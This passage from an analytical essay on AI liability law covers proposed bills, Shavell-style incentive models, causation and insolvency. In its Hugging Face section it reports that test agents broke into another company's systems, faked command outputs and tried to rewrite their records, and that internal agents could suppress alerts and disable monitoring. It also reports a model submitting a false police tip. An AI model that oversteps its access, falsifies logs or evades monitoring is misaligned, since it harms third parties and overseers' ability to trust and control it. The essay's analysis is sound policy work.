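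Current law also has gaps. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

The administration has relied on more than lawsuits. On October 9, 2026, its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, or face unspecified consequences. Kahn called this the closest the administration had come to requiring anything of AI companies. It is a modest ex-ante standard, and liability depends on it because people cannot sue over incidents they never hear about.

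### Four proposals and what each would make victims prove

None of the four main proposals for changing the rules is law. They differ most in what a victim would have to prove.

| Proposal | What the victim would have to prove | Can a careful developer still be liable? | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Lack of reasonable care, a broken warranty, or an unreasonably dangerous defect, and that this caused the harm | Yes, if the system was defective | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 and referred to committee |
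| Future of Life Institute model bill | Catastrophic harm caused by a frontier model | Yes | Published in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking abilities | No, on the summary available | Announced by October 1, 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Harm caused by the developer's AI agent | Yes | Released in October 2026 as a discussion draft |

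The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would settle the dispute over whether AI systems are products by defining them as products. Victims could then sue for careless design, careless warnings or a broken promise about the system. They could also bring a strict liability claim over a system in "a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to people who use or foreseeably misuse it, even if the developer "exercised all possible care".

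How strict this would be depends on the word "defective", which the bill doesn't define for the strict claim. In a claim for careless design, the victim would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. The bill doesn't require this proof for the strict claim, but a court might require it, since judges are used to deciding design cases that way. A developer that had chosen the best available design could then still avoid liability, and the victim would again have to argue about choices made inside the company.

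The bill would help victims with that argument. It counts training, testing and auditing as part of a system's design, so a lawyer could attack half-hearted red-teaming directly. It also counts unexpected skills and behaviours, which would stop a developer from claiming that a dangerous ability was never part of the design. In a case about careless design, a court could infer a defect from the accident itself, much as in Lior's red-light example, if such accidents ordinarily result from defects. The sponsors stress in a Senate Judiciary Committee summary that the bill doesn't tell companies which steps to take and relies on liability to make them build safer products.

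Bexis (2025), on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, objected that the bill's findings about harm from chatbots rest on lawsuits in which no court had yet decided who was liable. As of August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act against non-consensual intimate images.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) comes closest to the strict liability of the economic model, but only for the largest accidents. It would declare frontier AI an abnormally dangerous activity, so judges would not have to decide whether it is one. The institute's main reason for strict liability is that outsiders cannot observe developers' care. Its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes proving negligence or defect as an impossible burden when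 the relevant choices are hidden inside a few labs.

The bill would apply when an AI model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Victims could add up deaths, injuries and damage over twelve months. A developer would be covered if it had carried out a training run using more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and controlled a model capable of that much harm. Businesses that only use or build on the model would be exempt, and developers could not shift liability to them by contract. A developer also could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own.

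These thresholds keep small companies and everyday mistakes out of the system, but they distort developers' incentives near the cutoff. Suppose an accident would cause $1.1 billion in property damage and no other harm. A precaution that reduces the damage to $900 million saves society $200 million, but it could save the developer the entire $1.1 billion, because victims of the smaller accident would have to prove negligence or a defect. A precaution that reduces the damage from $900 million to $500 million might save the developer nothing. Adding up damage over a year should reduce this second problem for a company that has many accidents, but not for a company that has a single large accident. The accident in the worked example, at exactly $1 billion, would just miss the threshold.

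Developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run and modify it, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years. This could discourage open releases, one of the downsides that Kahn sees in strict liability generally. A developer that sells access can raise its prices to cover the risk and cut off a dangerous customer, but one that has given the weights away can do neither. Some would consider fewer open releases the right result if the models are dangerous enough, since the harm is no smaller when the model is free. Kahn also warns that strict liability could lead AI companies to enter their customers' businesses, presumably because a developer that pays for customers' mistakes would rather run the service itself.

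The bill by Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy is much narrower. It deals with hacking and would expose both the developers and the operators of AI agents to criminal and civil liability, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). It could close the gap over intent in the hacking statute. But Stanciuc says a developer's liability would depend on whether it reasonably limited its models' hacking skills, so a court would still have to judge the quality of safeguards that it may not be able to see properly.

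A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the opposite approach. Her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The economic argument for strict liability is strongest for third parties, because they have no contract with the developer and no say in how it runs its models.

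The three proposals would treat the Hugging Face break-in differently. The data the agents are known to have taken was fairly harmless, mostly answers to a test of hacking ability, so the institute's bill would almost certainly not apply. Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, the dispute would be over whether OpenAI's limits were reasonable. Trahan's draft would leave the victim to prove what the agents did and what it cost. Of the three, only Trahan's would give a developer a direct reason to take precautions that outsiders cannot see against an incident of this size.

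Congress may also decide indirectly whether AI developers are strictly liable. Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies while overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on its wording, such a law could replace a state's strict liability statute with something closer to negligence. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would let states keep stronger protections.

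### Paying twice for the same insurance

The law professor Mark Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (abstract posted by Robinette on a law blog) that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off, even if it makes developers more careful. Many victims already have insurance. Suppose an AI system's mistake puts someone in hospital, and their health insurer pays. Under strict liability, the developer's insurer covers the same injury, and the developer raises its prices to pay the premium. Customers then pay twice to insure against the same hospital bill, and this extra cost may exceed the value of the extra safety.

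In the worked example, moving from negligence to strict liability saves society $10 million a year by improving care, but the developer now expects to pay $40 million a year in damages, where before it paid nothing. If insurance and legal costs add more than 25 cents to each dollar of damages, the change does more harm than good. Shavell cites estimates well above this, of a dollar or more in costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.

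But costs like these come mainly from ordinary accidents, where lawyers spend a lot of time on fairly small sums. A $1 billion case is unlikely to generate another $1 billion in fees. Strict liability also makes each case simpler, because nobody has to argue about care, although there will be more cases. It also discourages projects that are not worth their risk, like the second model that would have cost society $10 million a year, and the calculation leaves out this benefit. And a health insurer can often recover what it spent from whoever caused the injury, which should reduce its premiums, though making the claim costs money too.

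Geistfeld's objection is weakest for catastrophes, because victims' own insurance would not cover most of the loss. An attack that shuts down a city's power for weeks, for example, would cause a lot of uninsured damage. Geistfeld may well be right about a chatbot that occasionally gives bad advice to people with good insurance. This difference is a better reason for a threshold like the institute's than the wish to spare small companies, although it doesn't explain why the threshold should be as high as $1 billion.

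### What happened when employers became liable without fault

The United States has tried switching from negligence to liability without fault on a large scale. At the start of the twentieth century, a worker injured on the job had to prove that the employer was negligent, and often lost. During the 1910s most states introduced workers' compensation, under which employers paid for workplace injuries regardless of fault. In exchange, workers gave up the right to sue, and received only part of their lost wages. Workers' compensation was therefore a weaker form of strict liability than in the economic model, which requires damages equal to the whole loss.

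States replaced negligence with workers' compensation at different times. *Liability for Industrial Accidents* (Chelius, 1976) used this to compare death rates from machinery accidents across states before and after the change, and found that deaths fell where workers' compensation was adopted. The theory predicts this result, since employers had to pay for more accidents and so had more reason to put guards on their machines.

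In *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace*, Fishback (1987) also compared states over time but got the opposite result for coal mining, where fatal accident rates rose after the law made employers liable for more accidents. Much of the care that prevented accidents was the miners' own, and employers could not observe it because miners worked in small groups, spread out underground, where a foreman could visit only occasionally. Many miners were paid by the ton, so they earned nothing for time spent propping up the roof. Better compensation meant that a miner lost a little less if a risk he took led to an accident, while the mine owner may have found it cheaper to pay for accidents than to supervise every group.

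Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, studied workers' compensation many decades later, when every state had it. They therefore compared states with more and less generous benefits, using a new federal count of deaths at work. Higher benefits were associated with fewer deaths, and they estimated that without workers' compensation the death rate would have been more than a fifth higher.

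The studies differ in period and method, but they most likely disagree because different people were able to prevent the accidents. A factory owner could make a machine safer whatever the workers did. Safety in a mine depended heavily on the miners, who were also the victims, and the company that paid compensation couldn't observe how careful they were. Frontier AI looks more like the factory when it harms strangers, such as a hospital's patients, who can't affect how a developer tests its models. It looks more like the mine when the victim is a business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts and then doesn't supervise it.

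Workplace accidents were also frequent. An employer could see its costs rise, make a change and find out within a year or two whether it had helped. The factory evidence therefore supports strict liability most strongly for AI accidents that are frequent enough for developers to learn from. It is much less informative about how hard a developer would look for a failure that has never happened.

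## Proving that an AI developer caused the harm

Someone harmed by AI may not know whose model caused the harm, or even that a model was involved, whereas a worker who lost a hand in a factory machine knew whose machine it was. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless, but they still have to prove that the developer caused their loss. Developers have less reason to take care the less often victims can prove this.

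### What the victim has to show

In an American civil case, the victim normally has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. The first part is the harm itself, which can be obvious, like a power cut, or easy to miss, like a copied database. The victim then has to connect the harm to a particular developer's model. A fraudulent email, for example, rarely contains evidence of which model wrote it.

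The victim also has to show that the harm would not have happened without the model, which lawyers call but-for causation. This is easier under strict liability than under negligence, because nobody has to work out what another month of testing would have found.

Even then, the developer may escape liability if someone else's later act broke the chain of causation between the model and the harm. That act is usually a deliberate crime, and courts tend to ask how foreseeable it was. In 1973 thieves broke into an explosives store near Anchorage and blew it up to hide the theft. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund*, Alaska's Supreme Court still held the storage company strictly liable, because an explosion was the danger that made storing explosives so risky. But in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives*, a federal appeals court rejected negligence and product liability claims against a company accused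 of making the fertiliser used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bomb. It held that the bombers' crime had broken the chain. AI developers will presumably argue that their models are more like fertiliser than stored explosives, and victims will argue the opposite.

### Agents, misuse and altered models

Causation is easiest to prove when an AI agent does harm on its own. No criminal has intervened, the attack clearly would not have happened without the agent, and whoever ran the agent probably has a record of what it did. The dispute is more likely to be about who pays. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get them into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer, who may have seen only a cancelled booking. The model's maker, the business that customised the agent, the cloud provider and the user could each be partly responsible.

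Causation is harder to prove when someone misuses a model. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to help break into a hospital's network. Unless the police catch the criminal or the developer finds the conversation, nobody can connect the attack to the model. Even if someone does, the developer can argue that the criminal would have succeeded with a rival's model. Every developer of a similar model could make the same argument, so the hospital might lose against all of them. Courts make an exception when each of two causes would have been enough to cause the harm, as when two fires merge before they reach a house, but it is unclear whether they would extend it to a rival model that the criminal never used.

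A developer may argue that it didn't cause the harm because the criminal could have used another company's model. This argument has some merit, since one company's safeguards prevent little harm if criminals can easily switch. But if every developer can escape liability this way, liability gives none of them a reason to build safeguards that would work if they all had them.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. Anyone can download the weights, train away the safeguards and run the altered model on a private computer. The developer then has no record of what the model did, and the attacker has no reason to keep one. Investigators who seize the computer might recognise the original model, because light retraining leaves most of the weights nearly unchanged. The developer can still blame whoever altered it. A victim would reply that people routinely strip safeguards from open models and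 the developer must have expected it. (The Future of Life Institute's bill would settle this in the victim's favour for foreseeable catastrophes.)

### How the chance of escaping payment reduces care

In Shavell's model, q is the chance that the victim sues. It can also stand for the chance that the developer pays after an accident it caused, which allows for victims who never discover the harm, cannot identify the model or lose in court. A strictly liable developer then minimises

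x + q × p(x) × L.

The developer in the worked example, facing a $1 billion accident, has these average yearly costs:

| Yearly care ($ million) | Cost if it always pays | Cost with a 30% chance of paying | Cost with a 20% chance of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| 10 | 70 | 28 | 22 |
| 20 | 60 | 32 | 28 |
| 40 | 70 | 49 | 46 |

If the developer has a 30% chance of paying, it cuts its spending on care from $20 million to $10 million, because the second $10 million would save it only $6 million in damages. With a 20% chance, even the first $10 million would save it only $8 million, so it spends nothing on care and society's total cost rises to $100 million.

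The developer will also run too many models. The second model, which would earn $50 million a year, was not worth its risk to society even with the best care. But because the developer has only a 30% chance of paying for the harm, the model costs it only $28 million, so it runs the model at a $22 million profit while society loses $20 million.

Weak liability still does some good, because Shavell showed that care generally increases with the size of the harm even when q, the chance that the developer has to pay, is below one. With a 20% chance of paying for a $3 billion accident, the developer would spend $20 million on care, although $40 million would be best.

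In practice, q will vary with the type of accident. A developer might expect to pay for nine in ten accidents caused by its own agents but only one in ten attacks by criminals using its model. It would then work hard to control its agents and do little about misuse, even if misuse was the larger danger. Under negligence, developers also favour care that is easy to prove. Strict liability removes that bias, but developers still have more reason to prevent harms that are easy to trace to them.

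### Raising damages to correct for escape

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, propose setting damages equal to the harm divided by the chance that the injurer pays. If the chance is 20%, damages for a $1 billion accident should be $5 billion, with $1 billion as compensation and $4 billion as punitive damages. The developer then expects to pay 20% × $5 billion, or $1 billion per accident, and goes back to spending $20 million on care.

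The court has to estimate the chance that an accident will be traced to the developer, which nobody can observe directly because untraced accidents produce no cases to count. In the example, the estimate can be far off and still work, since damages of $5 billion lead the developer to make the right choice if the true chance is anywhere between 10% and 40%. But if the true chance is 80%, the developer expects to pay $4 billion per accident and spends too much on care.

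The same reasoning gives no grounds for punitive damages when an injurer could not have escaped. Polinsky and Shavell apply this to the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Everybody knew whose ship it was, so the $5 billion in punitive damages that a jury awarded had no gap to fill. (The US Supreme Court later cut the award to about $500 million for other reasons.)

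American courts would struggle to apply the formula. They usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so a careful developer held strictly liable would not have to pay them. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court also said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. The formula gives a punitive award of nine times the compensation when the chance of paying is 10%, and a higher one when the harm is harder to trace. A legislature could avoid some of these limits by writing a multiple into a statute, as Congress did when it tripled damages in antitrust cases, but this would not help if the developer could not pay the larger award.

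### Tracing the break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in was easier to trace than most AI accidents are likely to be, because the victim, Hugging Face, was a technology company that noticed the attack itself. According to KQED, it shut the intrusion down days before OpenAI, the attacker's developer, linked the attack to its own testing. A school or a small hospital might not have noticed the attack.

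Investigators needed OpenAI's records to work out which models were responsible. Hugging Face could hardly have learned this from its own servers. OpenAI gave access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which brought in a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what they learned from about 1,300 records of agents' activity. About 700 agents had joined the attack. Most ran on an unreleased internal model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

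The records were not entirely reliable. In more than 7% of them, agents had made a command appear to return something it had not. Greenblatt says the fakes that investigators saw were easy to notice. Agents also tried to rewrite the records afterwards, but the investigators saw no sign that they had altered the originals. A court could probably have relied on this evidence, but it might have more trouble with future agents that are better at hiding what they did. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

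The investigators covered only part of what a lawsuit would need. A victim would have to know the quality of OpenAI's safeguards to prove negligence, and the extent of the intrusion to prove damages under any liability rule, but the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded both. In the LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, readers pointed to METR's estimate that the analysis used about $400,000 worth of AI. OpenAI paid for this, which few victims could afford to do.

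The investigators also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. An investigator with access to an AI model could test but-for causation by running it many times, changing one condition and seeing whether it still attacks, which is impossible with a car crash. A court would want that evidence, and would need to order that the model be preserved and that experts be allowed to use it.

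### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. If a court agrees, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the agents' behaviour was too surprising for the company to be responsible.

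According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. It isn't seeking damages on behalf of anyone who suffered a loss, so it avoids having to prove how much each victim lost, but the penalties have little to do with the size of the harm. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count many more violations, and the profits might be worth far more than the penalties.

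According to the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 of those 80 incidents public. If victims could learn about incidents only from public disclosures, and always won when they sued, OpenAI would pay for at most about a third of its accidents. The developer in the worked example would then spend $10 million on care instead of $20 million. The real share could be higher, because OpenAI told some outside organisations about incidents privately, or lower, because victims often lose. Many of the incidents may also have harmed nobody outside the company.

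Bonta's office could subpoena OpenAI before suing, while a private victim usually has to name a defendant and state a plausible claim before getting discovery. Even so, the office alleges in its complaint that OpenAI withheld details of the full set of incidents and sent mostly public material and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the office and published detailed reports, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

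### The false police tip

The false tip that Anthropic disclosed in October was a much smaller incident and far harder to trace. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them 81 days later. They then found the message in the site's records, marked as spam.

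The police had the evidence all along but had no reason to look at it or to suspect an AI company. If the tip had sent detectives after an innocent person, that person could have sued only if someone discovered where the tip came from. Without Anthropic's disclosure, the chance of Anthropic paying damages would have been close to zero.

Other people affected by such incidents may still not know about them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) leaves out the names of the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic notified the government agencies concerned and considers the real-world impact minimal. Withholding the names is probably right in these cases, but after a more serious incident, a company's customers might need its name to find out that someone had accessed their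 data.

A developer that keeps records can find rare incidents by searching them. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts before reporting four earlier incidents in which its models reached real systems during security tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. A victim could therefore have sued both companies, and each could have argued that the other was more to blame.

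### Rules that make causation easier to prove

When two companies contribute to the same harm, courts can hold them jointly and severally liable. The victim may then collect full damages from either company, and the one that pays can recover a share from the other. This rule helps victims who can identify a developer but cannot tell how much of the fault lies with the business that set up the agent, though many American states have limited it. Anat Lior told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies hosting or deploying their models may deserve a share.

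Splitting the damages weakens the developer's incentive to take care, since a developer certain to pay 30% of the damages has the same incentive as one with a 30% chance of paying them all. In the worked example, it would cut its spending on care to $10 million. The split may still be worthwhile if the other company can prevent accidents more cheaply, for instance by checking that a test environment has no internet connection.

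Joint liability doesn't help a victim who cannot show that a given developer contributed to the harm. Courts can sometimes infer this from circumstances, much as Lior suggests they can infer fault when a driverless car runs a red light. If an agent's messages appear in a victim's system minutes after a developer's test began, a court may not need to examine the model's internal workings to link the two. General statistics are weaker evidence. Suppose one developer's model is behind 70% of AI-assisted attacks and a rival's is behind the other 30%. A court that relied on those figures alone would hold the first developer liable for every attack, including those that involved the rival's model.

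California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* in 1980. Daughters of women who had taken DES, a drug given during pregnancy, developed cancer and could not tell which company had made their mothers' pills. The court allowed them to collect damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. This works less well for AI, because the companies made DES to the same formula, while one AI model can be much more dangerous than another. If four equally large developers shared the cost of every untraceable accident, a developer that spent the second $10 million on care would prevent $20 million of expected harm but reduce its own expected liability by only $5 million.

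Better records would address the problem more directly. After the Hugging Face incident, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The immediate incident reports that the administration demands would also alert some victims that they have a claim. Neither measure would help much with open-weight models running on private computers, because the developer has nothing to log.

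### The European directives

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive deals with proof in more detail than American law does. It applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, including software, and makes companies liable for defective ones without proof of fault. The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

If a victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes causation if the damage is the kind that such a defect typically causes. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim may have to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of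 these presumptions.

These rules should help most when the victim already knows which product was involved, as with an agent running under a known account. They help less when an unknown attacker used an unidentified model, because the victim must first know which company to sue. When someone misuses a model, the directive prevents the company from reducing its liability merely because a third party contributed to the damage, but the victim must still establish that the model was defective. Open-weight models may fall outside the directive altogether, because it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control also takes on the maker's liability.

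The directive also allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. Hugging Face could not claim under it because it is a company. If an attack shut down a hospital, injured patients might recover their losses, but the hospital could not. In the worked example, if only $300 million of the $1 billion loss were recoverable, the developer would again spend just $10 million on care.

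In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would also have helped businesses bring fault-based claims under national law. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in early 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so businesses harmed by AI still depend on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

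### Whether liability leads developers to hide evidence

Strict liability gives a developer a reason to hide that its model was involved in a harm, though not to hide how careless it was. In the worked example, a developer that takes proper care and always pays for the harm it causes expects to owe $40 million a year. Halving its chance of having to pay when harm occurs, by deleting records early, would save it $20 million a year. The incentive grows with damages. At the proper level of care, each percentage point off that chance saves $400,000 a year when damages are $1 billion and $2 million when they are $5 billion.

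The 2026 incidents give mixed evidence about whether developers will disclose what they know. Anthropic volunteered information about a tip that the police would almost certainly never have traced. OpenAI let outside investigators read its agents' records, but disclosed only about a third of its incidents publicly, if California's figures are right. The state then used OpenAI's own admissions and research against it, which may make other companies less willing to disclose. But both companies were also protecting their reputations and dealing with politicians, and neither faced strict liability for billions of dollars, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a developer facing such liability would do.

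There is some evidence from medicine that openness need not increase lawsuits. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that the rate of new claims then fell by about a third, and that lawsuits fell further. They compared a single health system before and after the change, so other causes may have contributed. Patients also know who treated them and can ask questions when something goes wrong, whereas many victims of AI could sue only if the developer disclosed something. An AI developer therefore has more to lose by being open.

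The law can make concealment less attractive. American judges can already let a jury assume that evidence a company destroyed would have hurt its case, although this deters only companies that someone manages to sue. A legislature could also multiply damages only for accidents that the developer failed to report. If a developer had a 20% chance of being caught hiding a $1 billion accident, damages of $5 billion for hiding it would make the expected payment $1 billion, the same as for reporting it. A modest discount for reporting would then make reporting cheaper than concealment.

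A developer can report only the accidents it knows about. If it never searches its records for them, it can keep its chance of having to pay damages low without hiding anything it has found. A rule that developers must keep their records for several years and search them regularly would help. Inspectors could enforce at least part of this rule, because they can check whether the records exist and whether anyone searched them.

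## Developers that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A victim who can prove their case may still go unpaid because the developer may not have enough money. This also affects how careful the developer is beforehand, since a company can't lose more than its assets, however much it owes.

### What an injurer stands to lose

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how much care such a company takes. If a strictly liable developer has assets y, and an accident would cause a larger loss L, it minimises

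x + p(x) × y

when it ought to minimise x + p(x) × L. Shavell proved that an injurer with very few assets takes no care at all, and that above a certain point its care rises with its assets.

In the worked example, where an accident causes $1 billion of harm, developers with different assets have these average yearly costs:

| Yearly care ($ million) | Cost with assets of $200 million | Cost with assets of $400 million | Cost with assets of $600 million |
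|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 10 | 22 | 34 | 46 |
| 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 |
| 40 | 46 | 52 | 58 |

With $200 million, the developer spends nothing on care. With $400 million it spends $10 million, and with $600 million it spends the full $20 million, even though it could pay for only 60% of the harm from an accident. It spends the full amount once it has more than $500 million, because the second $10 million of care cuts the risk of an accident by two percentage points, and 2% of $500 million is $10 million.

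A developer that might also avoid being sued has even less reason to be careful. If it has $600 million and an even chance of having to pay, it behaves as if it had $300 million and was certain to pay, so it spends $10 million on care. Doubling the damages to $2 billion to offset its chance of avoiding suit would change nothing, because it would still have only $600 million to pay with.

These figures assume, as Shavell does, that spending on care doesn't reduce the assets at stake. In reality, victims can't collect money that has already been spent on testing, so care is slightly cheaper for a company that would lose everything in an accident anyway. In the example, this lowers the assets needed for $20 million of care from $500 million to $490 million. The effect is small because accidents are unlikely, but some economists have argued that it could lead poor companies to take the right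 amount of care or even too much. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) replies that a company acting for its shareholders would pay out spare cash as dividends rather than leave it for victims to collect, so every dollar spent on care would cost the shareholders a full dollar.

Limited assets reduce care less under negligence than under strict liability, because a developer that takes the care negligence requires owes nothing. If a court could verify all $20 million of care, a developer would spend it once its assets exceeded $200 million, compared with $500 million under strict liability. If the court could verify only the first $10 million, a developer would spend that much once it had $100 million, compared with $250 million under strict liability. A developer with $150 million would then spend $10 million on care under negligence and nothing under strict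 liability. Strict liability gets more care than this imperfect court only from developers with more than $500 million, which also spend the $10 million that the court cannot verify.

### Risks that only a poor company would take

The developer with $600 million takes proper care, but it will still run models that it shouldn't. For example, the second model considered earlier would earn $50 million a year but cost society $60 million even with proper care. A developer with $600 million expects to pay only $44 million of that, so it runs the model and makes $6 million while society loses $10 million. A developer with $200 million makes $30 million, and society loses $50 million. In Shavell's example, an electricity company builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because the company has only $100 million to lose.

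Poor companies can also undercut richer ones, since they expect to pay for less of the harm they cause. In van ’t Veld and colleagues' model, if companies of every size are equally efficient at production and safety, making an industry liable drives out all but the smallest. Large companies can outcompete small ones if they are much better at preventing accidents. Training a frontier model costs so much that tiny companies are unlikely to take over that business, but they could more easily take over risky work that uses someone else's model.

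### Which AI developers could pay $20 billion

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, published in December 2025, Cristian Trout asked whether frontier developers could pay an unexpected bill of $20 billion, roughly the most commercial insurance coverage a company can buy. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, since each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

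Many of the start-ups probably couldn't pay for the harm they cause. Most of their value lay in algorithms, brands and staff, which victims couldn't easily turn into money. Staff can also leave for a competitor at any time, because California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements. Trout thought that OpenAI and Anthropic might raise the money from investors, unless the accident scared investors off. xAI looked better able to pay because it had a supercomputer, whose chips were worth about $4 billion if the company owned them, and the backing of Elon Musk, the world's richest person. But Musk's fortune would help victims only if he thought xAI was worth rescuing, since shareholders don't have to pay a company's debts.

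The start-ups' finances were changing quickly. Trout put Anthropic's yearly revenue at about $2 billion and its valuation at about $60 billion. Revenue was growing fast, but the company wasn't yet profitable. Trout expected the start-ups to end up either easily able to pay for a disaster or far short of the money needed.

OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly, from $3.7 billion in 2024 to a projected $13 billion in 2025, but projections it made in 2024 implied a $14 billion loss in 2026. A company losing that much would probably have to raise most of the money for damages from investors, who might refuse if customers had left or a government had made the company withdraw its models.

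Trout concluded, with some surprise, that inability to pay is not the industry's biggest problem. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. If Trout is right, this is a problem for liability in general, because liability works only by putting a company's money at risk. But Trout may be too pessimistic, because lenders and directors also influence what a company does, and they would probably take seriously a realistic chance of losing $20 billion.

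### What a valuation is worth to victims

A developer's valuation can overstate how much victims of an accident could collect from it. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, but a valuation mostly reflects expected future profits, and a serious accident could wipe out many of them.

Suppose a developer valued at $300 billion causes $50 billion of harm, and afterwards its assets, including the business itself, are worth $30 billion. New investors wouldn't put in money to pay the victims, because the claims exceed what the company is worth. Any lenders with collateral would take their part first, and the victims would share the rest with other creditors. If there were no such lenders, and suppliers of computing power claimed $100 billion for cancelled contracts, the victims would hold a third of the claims and get about $10 billion. They might receive some of it as shares in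 the reorganised company.

The developer's owners, however, would have lost $300 billion. In Shavell's model, y is both what the injurer can lose and what the victims can collect, but for a highly valued company these amounts can be very different. The company's care depends on what its owners can lose, so a developer with little cash may have a stronger reason to be careful than its accounts suggest. This extra reason disappears if the company is about to fail anyway. Trout similarly criticizes the model for leaving out future profits.

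### Subsidiaries and open-weight developers

A rich company can limit how much it can lose from a risky activity by putting that activity into a subsidiary. Limited liability means that shareholders, including parent companies, normally lose no more than they invested. American courts make a parent pay its subsidiary's debts mainly when the parent has abused the arrangement, for instance to commit fraud. If a company worth $5 billion ran the model in the worked example through a subsidiary with $200 million, the group would have no financial reason to spend anything on care. A parent that trained or operated the model itself could still be liable for its own conduct, so a subsidiary protects the parent best when the parent has little involvement in the activity.

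A company can also escape liability by giving dangerous work to a small contractor. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes how, in 1973, Allied Chemical handed production of a pesticide called Kepone to a small company owned by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and fumes occasionally stopped traffic nearby. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined the contractor $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32. A frontier developer could similarly license its model to a small company that runs AI agents in a dangerous field, under a contract that makes that company responsible for accidents.

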